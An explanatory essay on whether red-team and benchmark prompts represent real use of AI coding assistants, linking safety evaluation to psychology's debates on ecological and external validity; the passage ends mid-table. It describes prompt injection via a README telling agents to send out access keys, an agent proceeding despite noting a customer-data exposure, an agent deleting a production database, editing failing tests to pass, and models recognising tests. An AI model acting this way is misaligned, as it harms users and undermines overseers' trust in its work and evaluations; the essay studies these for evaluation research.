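# How well red-team and benchmark prompts represent real use of coding assistants

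## Red-team prompts, benchmarks and coding assistants

AI coding assistants are programs that help developers write, read, run and repair code. Each is built on a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and code and produces text in response to an input called a prompt. Companies test these assistants for skill and safety before release, mostly with benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, both fixed so that models can be compared. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its failures.

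In both red-teaming and benchmarking, an evaluator writes or picks the prompts. Developers then use the released assistant on their own code, with their own requests and habits. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that real use often differs significantly from what a system's builders assumed. Researchers have only recently begun to measure that difference for coding assistants and to ask how it affects claims about safety.

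### Completion, chat and agents

The oldest form of assistant is completion, in which the tool proposes the next line or a whole function as the developer types, and the developer accepts, changes or ignores it. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2021, brought completion into wide use. Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. They write pieces of code, explain errors and answer questions in a separate window. The developer has to transfer everything into her own environment, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out, so a person handles the code before it runs.

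A coding agent removes that step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a project's files, edit them, run commands and check the results over many steps. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes this as the developer moving from driver to reviewer. The same product can work under close supervision or alone, so *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy by what the human still approves. According to the paper, the security risk changes when the tool starts to run commands, because a mistake can then damage the developer's machine, and again when the human stops approving each step and reviews only the finished result.

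Use of coding assistants has moved quickly towards agents. In March 2025, Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, had 2.5 times as many completion users as agent users. InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026 agent users outnumbered completion users two to one. A set of completion prompts written in early 2025 would therefore poorly represent how most Cursor users worked a year later.

The words a developer types are only a small part of what the model receives. The rest comes from the scaffold (also called a harness), the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the Codex scaffold sends. It first gives the model general instructions from OpenAI and a list of tools it may call, such as one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It then specifies which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first.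 After that, it adds any standing instructions that the developer or the project has saved, and the name of the current folder. The developer's request comes last. In Bolin's example, the request is a line asking for a diagram in the project's README file.

The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. The scaffold runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can run to hundreds of calls before the developer gets an answer. By then, most of the prompt may be file contents and command output that nobody wrote for an assistant.

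The same model can cause harm much more often in one scaffold than in another. For *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 212 programming tasks that each contain a danger, and ran 11 models on them in up to five scaffolds. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm at least once in four tries on 28.4% of the scored tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and on 77.0% in Codex. It completed harmless versions of the tasks equally often in both. Codex's standing instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", which may be part of the reason. In one Codex run, another model, Kimi-K3, noted that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but cited its instruction to work autonomously and went ahead. Feng and colleagues had switched off Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox, so the 77.0% figure does not show how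 often GLM-5.3 would cause harm in Codex with those protections on.

### Four kinds of safety failure

An assistant can help with malicious code, for example by writing a program that collects the passwords saved in other people's browsers when a user asks for one. Some requests are less clearly malicious. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats a request to explain a common attack on websites as realistic for a developer, and counts a failure only when the assistant reveals operational details of malicious activity.

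A coding assistant can also write insecure code for a user who means no harm. For example, when asked for a login page, it might write one that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, which lets a visitor read the whole database by typing a command. Jha and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards code for running and satisfying the literal request, even though most requests don't include security requirements.

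A third danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions in a file. For example, an attacker writes in a project's README that any AI agent should send the project's access keys to an outside address, and an agent reading the file during an ordinary task obeys. Filtering out such sentences is difficult because, as Jha and colleagues note, legitimate documentation is also full of instructions, such as how to install the software.

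Finally, an agent can act against its user's wishes without any attacker. Feng and colleagues cite the company Replit, which acknowledged in 2025 that an agent doing development work had deleted data from a production database, which a live service depends on. A less obvious example is an agent that is asked to fix a bug but edits the failing test so that it passes.

Malware requests, prompt injection, destructive deletion and insecure code need different tests. A malware request can be tested with a single message. A test for prompt injection needs a file containing the injected instructions, and a test for deletion needs something whose loss would matter and a task that gives the agent a reason to access it. Insecure code appears in answers to innocent requests, so a collection of openly malicious prompts will miss much of it.

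### Where test prompts come from

Many red-team prompts come from experts. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes experts in misuse or the subject matter from members of the public, who need no attack training and may stumble on uses that experts would not consider.

Language models now also help to generate prompts. For ASTRA, Xu and colleagues chose the dimensions along which coding requests vary, such as the type of bug, the type of task and the kind of program, and a language model helped to fill in the details. ASTRA's search then favoured prompts similar to those that had already caused errors. The team kept to requests that a developer might plausibly make, and criticised attacks that place a request inside fiction or puzzles. But a plausible request is not necessarily a common one, and the team chose its dimensions because it expected them to produce failures.

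Evaluators base other prompts on logs of real exchanges, choosing those that caused trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes tests based on difficult conversations from real traffic, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. These tests concern general safety topics more than coding, but the warning that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" applies to any set of prompts chosen this way.

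A last source is GitHub, where developers publish code and report problems in posts called issues. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding skill, takes its tasks from these issues, and safety benchmarks have borrowed the idea. Feng and colleagues adapted GitHub issues and records of known software weaknesses. A model proposed ten scenarios at a time, a model reviewer scored them for realism and five other qualities, and people checked the doubtful ones. A coding agent then built the tasks. The researchers tried each task on a small model and aimed for tasks on which that model did cause harm. They also required that the danger lie on the path to finishing the work, so that no agent could avoid it by luck. These choices make sense in a test of how agents handle danger, but they make danger far more common in the benchmark than in a developer's ordinary work.

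### The test distribution and the deployment distribution

Let P, the deployment distribution, stand for the mix of prompts and situations that an assistant meets in real use, and Q, the test distribution, for the mix from which an evaluation draws. A situation x here means everything the model receives: the request, the scaffold's additions, the files and the earlier turns. P includes attacks, since some users do ask for malware and some developers do open hostile files. If f(x) is the probability that the assistant fails in situation x, then

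failure rate in use = Σ P(x) f(x)

failure rate in the test = Σ Q(x) f(x)

Suppose an assistant fails in 30% of hard situations and 0.1% of routine ones. A test of only hard situations gives a failure rate of 30%. If one real situation in a thousand is hard, the same assistant's failure rate in use is about 0.13%, and roughly three quarters of its failures happen in routine situations that the test left out. More generally, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model, the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Psychologists have long discussed the gap between study results and the real world as a matter of ecological and external validity, and statisticians can sometimes correct for it by reweighting the results.

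Benchmark requests can differ from those in real use. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions at the start. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, who often wanted existing code explained, and who corrected and redirected the agent over many turns.

The same request can carry different risks in a test and in real use. "Clean up the old files" is harmless in an empty test folder but dangerous in one that holds the only copy of a customer's records. OpenAI acknowledged a similar mismatch for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. It published the usual safety results from conversational tests but said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a model it would not deploy in a general chat application. Feng and colleagues also criticize earlier agent benchmarks, many of which use nearly empty project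 folders and hostile instructions that are easy to spot.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional evaluations. The real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, so some of the contrast could reflect subject matter. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. Recognising a test does not by itself change behaviour, and Feng and colleagues think the bias could go either way, because a model may continue despite a danger if it takes the exercise for a test of skill, or refuse harmless work if it takes it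 for a safety test. The clues are strictly part of x, but they deserve separate attention because a test that looks realistic to a person can still contain clues that a model detects.

### Four purposes of a test

Red-teaming is unrepresentative on purpose. *STAR* (2024) defines it by its intent to elicit undesirable behaviour, which distinguishes it from innocuous use, and anyone looking for a rare failure would waste most of their effort if they used typical prompts. The difference between red-team prompts and real ones is therefore a problem only for some of the conclusions an evaluator might want to draw.

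One purpose of these prompts is to show that a failure can happen. A single reproduced case is enough, and it matters little if the prompt is odd, as long as the situation could arise. Kaur calculates that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, limited only by the procedure's false-alarm rate, but that a clean result is almost no evidence either way when the harm is rare.

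Red-team prompts can also probe the worst case, meaning how the assistant holds up against a determined attacker. These prompts should resemble attackers' best efforts rather than ordinary requests. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets a set number of attempts to overcome the model's refusals, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. Feng and colleagues similarly count a task as harmful if any one of four runs caused harm. Such scores depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 10%, at least one of four would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Reading that as the risk in a single session would overstate the risk by a factor of more than three, even if the tasks were typical of real use.

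Evaluators also use tests to rank models, and for this purpose the scores can be far from the rates in real use as long as the order is right. OpenAI presents the scores on its difficult prompts as a guide to relative performance. But the order can change with the scaffold a model runs in. In the results of Feng and colleagues, GLM-5.3 had a lower rate of harm than Kimi-K3 in Mini-SWE-agent (28.4% of tasks against 39.6%) but a much higher rate in Codex (77.0% against 43.6%). A company choosing between the two would need to know which scaffold its developers would use.

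The gap between Q and P matters most when a test is used to estimate how often a failure happens in use. That estimate requires either a test that matches real use in its requests and surroundings and that the model can't recognize as a test, or a correction for the mismatch. Williams and colleagues argue that conventional evaluations remain crucial for stress-testing but are poorly suited to estimating failure rates, and propose replaying real conversations through the new model instead. OpenAI's reports have begun to separate stress-testing from estimating failure rates. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for "challenging" and "representative" prompts, and the Astra card adds a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

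Attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Xu and colleagues report rates above 50% for insecure code in models that had been hardened against attack. Because the attempts were meant to elicit insecure code, these rates don't measure what share of a developer's ordinary requests would result in a vulnerability, though they are easily mistaken for an estimate of it.

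## Ecological and external validity in psychology

Psychologists were arguing about unrepresentative test material decades before coding assistants existed. Much of psychology rests on laboratory experiments that use a few simplified tasks. Researchers usually hope to learn something from them about people outside the laboratory, who face other tasks in other surroundings. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought most experiments gave no grounds for that hope. In the 1940s and 1950s he developed two ideas, ecological validity and representative design, which many later psychologists confused with each other.

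### Brunswik's two ideas

Brunswik wanted to know how people judge things they cannot observe directly. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The judge cannot observe whether the defendant will abscond, and has to rely on cues such as age, the offence and ties to the community. None of these cues is fully reliable, since some defendants without a permanent home turn up for trial and some with one abscond.

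Ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, is the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. To find the ecological validity of community ties as a cue to whether a defendant will abscond, a researcher would record how strong each defendant's ties were and whether the defendant absconded in many past cases, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation near 0 would mean that the cue was useless, and one near 1 or −1 would mean that it predicted absconding almost perfectly. The correlation describes the judge's environment, not how lifelike an experiment is.

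Representative design is the rule that researchers should sample experimental situations from the environment they want to generalise to, just as they sample people from a population. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, derives the rule from ordinary sampling theory, under which a result extends only to the kinds of people and circumstances sampled. Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard because they applied this principle to people but not to circumstances. Hammond, who had been his student, gives the example of research on how accurately people judge one another's traits. A study might use several hundred judges but only one person for them to judge, and the researchers would still draw conclusions about judging people in general.

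Brunswik also objected to systematic design, the standard method of his day, in which a researcher varies a few factors and holds the rest constant, or combines every value of one factor with every value of another. In court, a defendant's sex may be correlated with the type of offence. If a researcher invents defendants by pairing each sex equally often with each offence, that correlation disappears, and some of the invented cases may be ones a judge would never meet. Brunswik complained that nobody could tell whether a given experiment was typical of life or "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

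His own 1944 study took the opposite approach. It concerned size constancy, the ability to see an object's size correctly even though its image on the eye shrinks with distance. Over four weeks, an experimenter accompanied a Berkeley graduate student from time to time as she went about her day. At random moments, the experimenter asked her to stop and estimate whichever length was most conspicuous to her. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig describe one exchange in which she chose a second-floor window and estimated it at three and a half feet. The experimenter also made an estimate, then measured the object's size, its distance and the size of its projected image.

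Brunswik sampled 180 situations on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home. The moments were random and the objects were whatever the student was paying attention to, so the experimenter could not choose convenient ones. The obvious weakness was that Brunswik sampled only one person.

Few researchers can follow people around for weeks. Hammond therefore proposed a compromise, in which researchers invent cases with the same statistical properties as real ones. The invented cases have the same cues, with the same range of values, and the cues occur together as often as they do in life. In a 1987 study, Hammond's team asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 roads from ten cues, such as lane width. The team took the values and correlations of most of the cues from highway department records and measured the rest from videotapes of the roads. Designers of synthetic test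 prompts for coding assistants could do the same, but they would first need to know how the features of real requests vary together.

Even Brunswik's followers rarely did this work. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of how people make judgments, 74 of them by researchers who cited Brunswik or his school. Of those 74, 42 used invented cases. In 33 of the 42, the researchers crossed every value of each cue with every value of the others, and none of them removed the unrealistic combinations. Only three of the 42 used a representative combination of cues. One reason was that the effects of two cues are easier to separate statistically if the cues are uncorrelated.

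### How "ecological validity" came to mean "like real life"

Today, most psychologists who call an experiment ecologically valid mean that it resembles everyday life, and often also that its results will hold there. Hammond traces this change in meaning to casual usage in the early 1970s. He finds it ironic that psychologists, who had mostly ignored or scorned representative design, began to demand something like it under the name "ecological validity", Brunswik's term for a different idea. The new demand also didn't require researchers to say what they were sampling from, which was the hard part of representative design.

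Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found that psychologists apply the term "ecological validity" to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, usually without defining it. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same experiment is ecologically valid and have no way to settle it. The few explicit definitions also differ. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, for example, called a study ecologically valid if its subjects experienced the environment as having the properties the investigator assumed it had. By that standard, a strange laboratory room is well suited to studying how children react to strange places, but not how they behave at home.

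Psychologists argued about ecological validity before the term existed. At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes they could open by pushing a latch, and timed how quickly they learned to escape. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure could not be expected to behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had not identified anything about the boxes that made them unfit for the purpose: "He simply names them unnatural."

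Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike, and quote Hammond's remark that there is "no such thing as a 'real-world'". Hammond meant that the phrase specifies no particular conditions, so a claim to generalise to the real world can't be checked. Holleman and colleagues recommend naming the context instead. They discuss an experiment in which pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers compared it with other "real-world interaction studies" and concluded that they could not say how much people look at their partners in any given real-world interaction. Holleman and colleagues think this was the wrong question. They would rather have separate accounts of attention while baking, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room, and then look for what these have in common. Similarly, a claim that a coding benchmark is realistic is incomplete unless it specifies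 which developers, tasks and scaffold the benchmark is realistic for.

Resemblance is still useful despite this criticism. A researcher who wants to know how people behave in supermarkets has good reason to make the laboratory more like a supermarket. But the laboratory has to resemble a particular setting in the respects that affect the behaviour under study, and the researcher has to find out which respects those are.

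### External validity, verisimilitude and veridicality

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the people, settings, materials and times of the original study. Psychologists contrast it with internal validity, the soundness of the conclusion that one thing caused another within the study. Representative design is one way to secure external validity, particularly for settings and materials.

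A lifelike study can have little external validity. The cake-baking experiment used a familiar activity and real partners, but people look at the bowl while they bake, so the result may not hold for two people talking over dinner. An artificial study can also produce a result that holds elsewhere. In a 1968 experiment, Dallett and Wilcox had people study lists of words with their heads either inside or outside an oddly shaped box full of coloured flashing lights. People recalled the words best in the same condition in which they had studied them. Godden and Baddeley later found the same pattern in scuba divers, who recalled words studied underwater better when they were underwater again.

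Neuropsychologists, who test people with brain injuries, want to use tests to judge whether a patient will manage at home, so they distinguish between verisimilitude and veridicality. Verisimilitude is the degree to which a test resembles the patient's daily life. For example, a virtual-reality supermarket where the patient has to find the items on a shopping list has high verisimilitude. Veridicality is the degree to which test scores predict how the patient gets on in daily life. Researchers measure it by comparing scores with something outside the test, such as observations of the patient's behaviour or the patient's own reports.

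A test can have either property without the other. An abstract puzzle on paper might predict very well who will forget to turn off the stove, while the virtual supermarket might predict badly, for instance because the examiner tells the patient exactly what to do and there are no distractions. Verisimilitude is much easier to obtain, since a designer can judge it by looking at the test, while veridicality requires data on what happens afterwards. A coding benchmark with a convincing project folder has verisimilitude, but only a comparison with developers' actual sessions could establish its veridicality.

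Veridicality can mean that test scores correlate with everyday outcomes, or that they predict how often a patient will fail at everyday tasks. A correlation shows that patients who do worse on the test also tend to do worse at home, but not that a patient who fails 30% of the test items will fail at 30% of household tasks.

### How the choice of questions produced overconfidence

For a long time, psychologists had no good evidence that representative design changed results. The clearest evidence later came from research on overconfidence, which had seemed to be one of the best-established flaws in human judgment. In a typical experiment, subjects answer two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people, and say how likely each answer is to be right. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage of answers they get right. When people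 were 100% confident, only about 80% of their answers were correct, and when they were 90% confident, about 75% were.

In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting proposed that much of this apparent overconfidence came from how the questions were chosen. Suppose a subject knows nothing about Atlanta and Baltimore except that Atlanta has one of the world's fifty busiest airports. She picks Atlanta as the larger city because cities with busy airports tend to be larger. Among the fifty largest American cities, this cue gives the right answer in 60% of the pairs where it can be used. If experience has taught her roughly how good the cue is, she will say she is 60% sure, and over many randomly chosen pairs she will be right 60% of the time. But Baltimore was the larger city, and an experimenter who likes surprising questions will include too many pairs like this one. If the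 cue misleads her in half of the chosen pairs, she will be right 50% of the time while still saying 60%, and will appear overconfident by 10 percentage points. Too many easy pairs would make the same person appear underconfident.

Gigerenzer's team tested this with two sets of questions. One consisted of pairs drawn at random from the larger German cities, and the other was selected in the usual way.

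| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |

People were slightly less confident on the selected questions, but not nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy.

The selected questions were also much harder, and critics suggested that difficulty alone could explain the result, since people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson examined this in 2000 with 130 data sets from earlier experiments. Hoffrage and Hertwig report that overconfidence averaged 9% in the 95 sets with selected questions and 1% in the 35 with representative ones, each with a margin of about 2 points. The difference remained after the team adjusted for difficulty.

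Winman had found something similar for hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an answer, that one would have known it all along. In one experiment, 42% of the selected questions produced the bias, compared with 29% of the representative ones. With the selected questions, 14 of the 20 subjects claimed more accuracy in hindsight than they had shown beforehand, while only three did with the representative questions.

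Representative sampling does not always matter this much. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's judgments on representative and unrepresentative cases, with mixed results. In one, livestock experts appeared to use nine to eleven cues when they rated invented pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated real pigs from photographs. In another, arbitrators in wage disputes relied on the same main cues in invented cases as in real ones. Research on visual perception has found little or no difference.

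A likely reason for the large effect on overconfidence is that the questions were selected based on what was being measured. The researchers were measuring how often people are wrong, using questions that people tend to get wrong. Choosing the questions by length or topic might not have biased the result. Evaluators select red-team prompts in the same way when they keep prompts because they made a model fail.

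### When an artificial setting is the right one

Some experimenters told Hammond that they did not need representative samples because they had no wish to generalise beyond the laboratory. Hammond thought the two sides had reached an impasse, but Mook set out a good defence of the experimenters' position in 1983. He argued that critics who dismiss a study as artificial often assume that its author meant to predict what happens in everyday life. Mook described four cases in which an author has a different aim and an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable.

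- The researcher asks whether something can happen, not whether it usually does. Trick questions about cities do prove that people can be overconfident.
- A theory predicts what ought to happen in the laboratory, and the researcher checks the prediction. Gigerenzer's theory implies that people will look underconfident on a set of questions whose cues are unusually reliable. Only an unrepresentative set can test that.
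- An effect appears even in unnatural conditions that ought to prevent it, which demonstrates its strength. In many experiments on aggression, the subject spends less than an hour in a laboratory and never meets the supposed victim. If anonymity makes people more aggressive even there, it is probably a powerful influence.
- The researcher creates conditions that have no counterpart in life, because life never separates the factors of interest. The box with flashing lights changed a person's surroundings and left the words and the task alone.

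Red-teaming to show that a failure is possible fits the first of Mook's four cases. None of the four covers estimating how often something happens, and Mook did not claim that any did.

Memory researchers disagreed more sharply. In 1978 Ulric Neisser complained that psychologists had hardly ever studied the interesting or socially significant aspects of memory, and called for research on how people use memory in daily life. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied with a parable about an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members want chemists to study rising dough and curdling sauces. They argued that other sciences could not have progressed without test tubes and vacuums. They distinguished lifelike methods from findings that generalise, and preferred the latter if they could have only one. They warned that an "obsession with ecological validity of method"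 could compromise real achievements.

Artificial settings can be enough for research into mechanisms. A chemist who understands fermentation from test tubes can explain why dough rises in any kitchen. But estimating what share of home-baked loaves fail requires sampling real kitchens, because that share depends on what bakers do.

### What subjects make of the situation

Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) argued in *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* that whether a laboratory result generalises depends on the meaning subjects give to the setting and to their own actions, more than on mundane realism, the surface similarity to everyday life that arguments about realism usually focus on. Pressing a button that gives someone an electric shock looks nothing like a fight, but if the subject presses it to hurt the other person, it may have the same causes as a punch. Even a very realistic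 staged quarrel would fail as a test of aggression if the subject took it for play-acting.

Berkowitz and Donnerstein also insisted that generalisation is an empirical question, and used as an example the weapons effect, the finding that people behave more aggressively when a weapon is in sight. A 1990 review by Carlson, Marcus-Newhall and Miller later found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations in laboratory studies and 0.17 in field studies. The two figures are close, but the field estimate comes from only five samples and its margin of error includes zero.

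If meaning matters so much, the most troublesome fact about an experiment may be that subjects know they are in one. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave subjects a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random numbers, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he came back. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. Orne then told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they persisted for hours at that too. Many had decided that it was a test of endurance.

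Orne concluded that subjects try to work out what a study is for, and that most want to be good subjects and help it succeed. He called the cues that reveal the study's purpose its demand characteristics. They include the instructions, the equipment, how the experimenter behaves and anything the subject has already heard about the research. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a 1979 comment on his paper, he described the subject as an active participant whose view of the whole situation can profoundly affect the result.

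Better sampling does not stop people from behaving differently when they know they are being studied. An experimenter could draw tasks at random from a person's working life and still get unusual behaviour, because the person would do them more carefully under observation than at other times. More realism helps only if the subject does not know about the experiment or forgets about it. The direction of the error is hard to predict because it depends on what the subject believes the experimenter wants. A similar problem arises when a language model can distinguish a test from real use, whether or not it has anything like a human subject's wish to please.

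### How well laboratory results hold in the field

Psychologists have tested whether laboratory findings generalise by comparing laboratory and field studies of the same topic. In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 such comparisons from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The size of an effect in the laboratory correlated with its size in the field at r = .73, and they concluded that laboratory research in psychology was producing truths rather than trivialities.

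Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. After he removed one possible outlier, the overall correlation was .71, almost the same as before. But the correlation varied widely between branches of psychology. It was much higher in industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, than in social psychology.

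| Branch | Comparisons | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | .71 | 30 of 215 |
| Industrial-organisational | 72 | .89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality | 22 | .83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social | 80 | .53 | 21 of 80 |

Without industrial-organisational psychology, the overall correlation fell to .55. Results also varied within each branch. Laboratory studies of gender differences did particularly badly. Studies of leadership reversed the general pattern, with a correlation of .93 in meta-analyses by social psychologists and .63 in those by industrial-organisational psychologists. However, these figures rest on seven and ten comparisons, respectively.

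Effect size explains part of the difference between industrial-organisational and social psychology. Small laboratory effects reversed direction in the field 22.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% for medium effects and 2.6% for large ones, and social psychologists study more small effects. But effect size cannot explain all of the difference. The correlation between laboratory and field results was higher in industrial-organisational psychology than in social psychology for both small effects (.53 versus .30) and medium effects (.84 versus .57), though the margins of error overlap.

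Mitchell offered another explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Researchers who study work tend to use laboratory tasks that resemble those of a real job. Social psychologists more often try to evoke the right thoughts and feelings with materials unlike those in the real setting, an approach Berkowitz and Donnerstein would accept. If Mitchell is right, surface realism matters more than Berkowitz and Donnerstein believed. His comparison can't establish this, because the two branches differ in their topics as well as their methods.

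A high correlation is also a poor guide to the size of any one effect. In Mitchell's data the average effect was r = .17 both in the laboratory and in the field, and the average difference between the two was .01. But the differences had a standard deviation of .18, as large as the average effect. A typical laboratory effect could therefore easily be absent in the field, or twice as large. For research on work, where the correlation was highest, *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* (2015) compared 203 pairs of effects and found an average of .25 in the laboratory and .14 in the field.

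These comparisons probably overstate how well laboratory findings hold up outside the laboratory. They cover only topics with enough research for a meta-analysis, which tend to be the successful ones, and they average over many studies, so the peculiarities of single experiments cancel out. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, warns against trusting a particular finding because the overall result is good. Mitchell concluded that external validity has to be assessed "finding by finding, setting by setting".

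### Which world a sample should represent

Representative design requires researchers to sample from the environment of interest but includes no rule for deciding where that environment ends. Brunswik admitted that he had never precisely defined the population from which he drew his 180 situations. Hoffrage had helped show that overconfidence disappears with random sampling, but he and Hertwig later found that this result also depends on where researchers draw the environment's boundary.

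A small example from Hoffrage and Hertwig shows why. Take six cities, A to F, from largest to smallest, and suppose that only A and C have a major airport, as large cities tend to. Having an airport is a usable cue to which of two cities is larger only if just one of them has one. There are eight such pairs, and the city with the airport is larger in seven of them, all except C against B, so the cue is right 87.5% of the time. If the set is restricted to the three largest cities, with nothing about them changed, only two usable pairs remain, A against B and B against C. The cue is right in the first and wrong in the second, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

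The same thing happens with real cities. Among German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with an intercity railway station was the larger one in 77% of usable pairs. Among those with more than 300,000, it was never the larger one. Gigerenzer's team had used the lower threshold in 1991 because it was a round number, and had not realised that the choice mattered.

To test whether the way questions are sampled affects overconfidence, Hoffrage gave Austrian students 100 pairs of American cities and asked which was larger. For ten students, he drew the cities at random from all those with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They were right 72.3% of the time and 70.7% confident on average, so they were underconfident by 1.6 points. For another ten, he drew at random from cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. They were right 61.5% of the time and 73.6% confident, so they were overconfident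 by 12.1 points. The students recognised more of the large cities, which made them more confident, although recognition was a poorer guide to size among those cities. The groups were small, but both sets of cities were random samples, and taken separately they would have led to opposite conclusions about whether students are overconfident.

Hoffrage and Hertwig say they have no general solution to the problem of choosing which population to sample from, and doubt that there is one. A random sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest, and also of the 10 largest. Insurers have the same problem when they estimate a customer's chance of dying within ten years, because the estimate depends on whether they group the customer by age, occupation, health or some combination.

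They do suggest some ways to make a defensible choice. A researcher can use a small, complete set, such as all the countries of Africa. She can build an artificial world and control what the subjects learn about it. She can count how often people come across different things. For German cities, that count would probably show that comparisons involving Frankfurt are common and those involving Zeulenroda are rare. Or she can do what Brunswik did and sample situations from the subject's own day. Even that samples only one person's days, just as a random sample of one company's requests to a coding assistant represents that company's developers and may misrepresent developers elsewhere.

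## What can be inferred from prompts that users do not send

An evaluator can infer nothing about the failure rate on P, the deployment distribution, from the rate measured on Q, the test distribution, without assuming something about how P relates to Q. Such an assumption can be reasonable, and some conclusions from red-teaming don't need one.

### Why a test needs a linking assumption

Suppose an assistant fails on every request in some group R, such as all requests in one programming language, and never fails on any other. Its failure rate in the test is R's share of Q, the distribution of test prompts, and its failure rate in use is R's share of P, the distribution of real requests. The two rates can take any values from 0 to 100%, because evaluators choose Q but don't control P. If R made up 99% of real requests but only one in 100,000 test prompts, the assistant would fail on almost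 every real request, yet a test of 520 prompts would have a 99.5% chance of finding no failures. A larger test would only measure R's share of Q more precisely.

Kaur uses this construction to prove that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without a linking assumption, meaning a claim that connects P to Q. The simplest is that P and Q are identical, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) openly assume in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A weaker one is that no situation is more than, say, ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test.

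Most practical corrections divide requests into kinds. Whatever the kinds are, it is always true that

failure rate in use = Σ (share of the kind in P) × (failure rate for that kind in use)

An evaluator can estimate the shares from usage logs, but the test measures failure rates only on its own prompts. To use those rates in the formula, the evaluator must assume that the assistant fails on each kind of request as often in the test as in use, and that every kind in P also occurs in Q. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* calls these conditions conditional invariance and support overlap, and treats violations of them as separate ways for a correction to fail.

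That 2026 paper is about audits for privacy leaks, but the same conditions appear in medicine. According to *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026), a result carries over from a study sample to a target population if the researcher recorded every relevant difference between the two or drew the sample at random from the target population.

Conditional invariance is a strong assumption for language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a model reworded 309 harmful chat requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was zero with the original wording but 14% with one of the rewordings. If wording alone matters this much, a model could easily fail at a different rate on malicious requests in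 a red-team set than on malicious requests in real use. A model that recognises the test could also respond differently to the same request.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe two models, the mix of requests both would receive in use, and a red-team set of mostly malicious requests.

| Kind of request | Share in use (P) | Share in red-team set (Q) | Model A fails | Model B fails |
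|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Security-related | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
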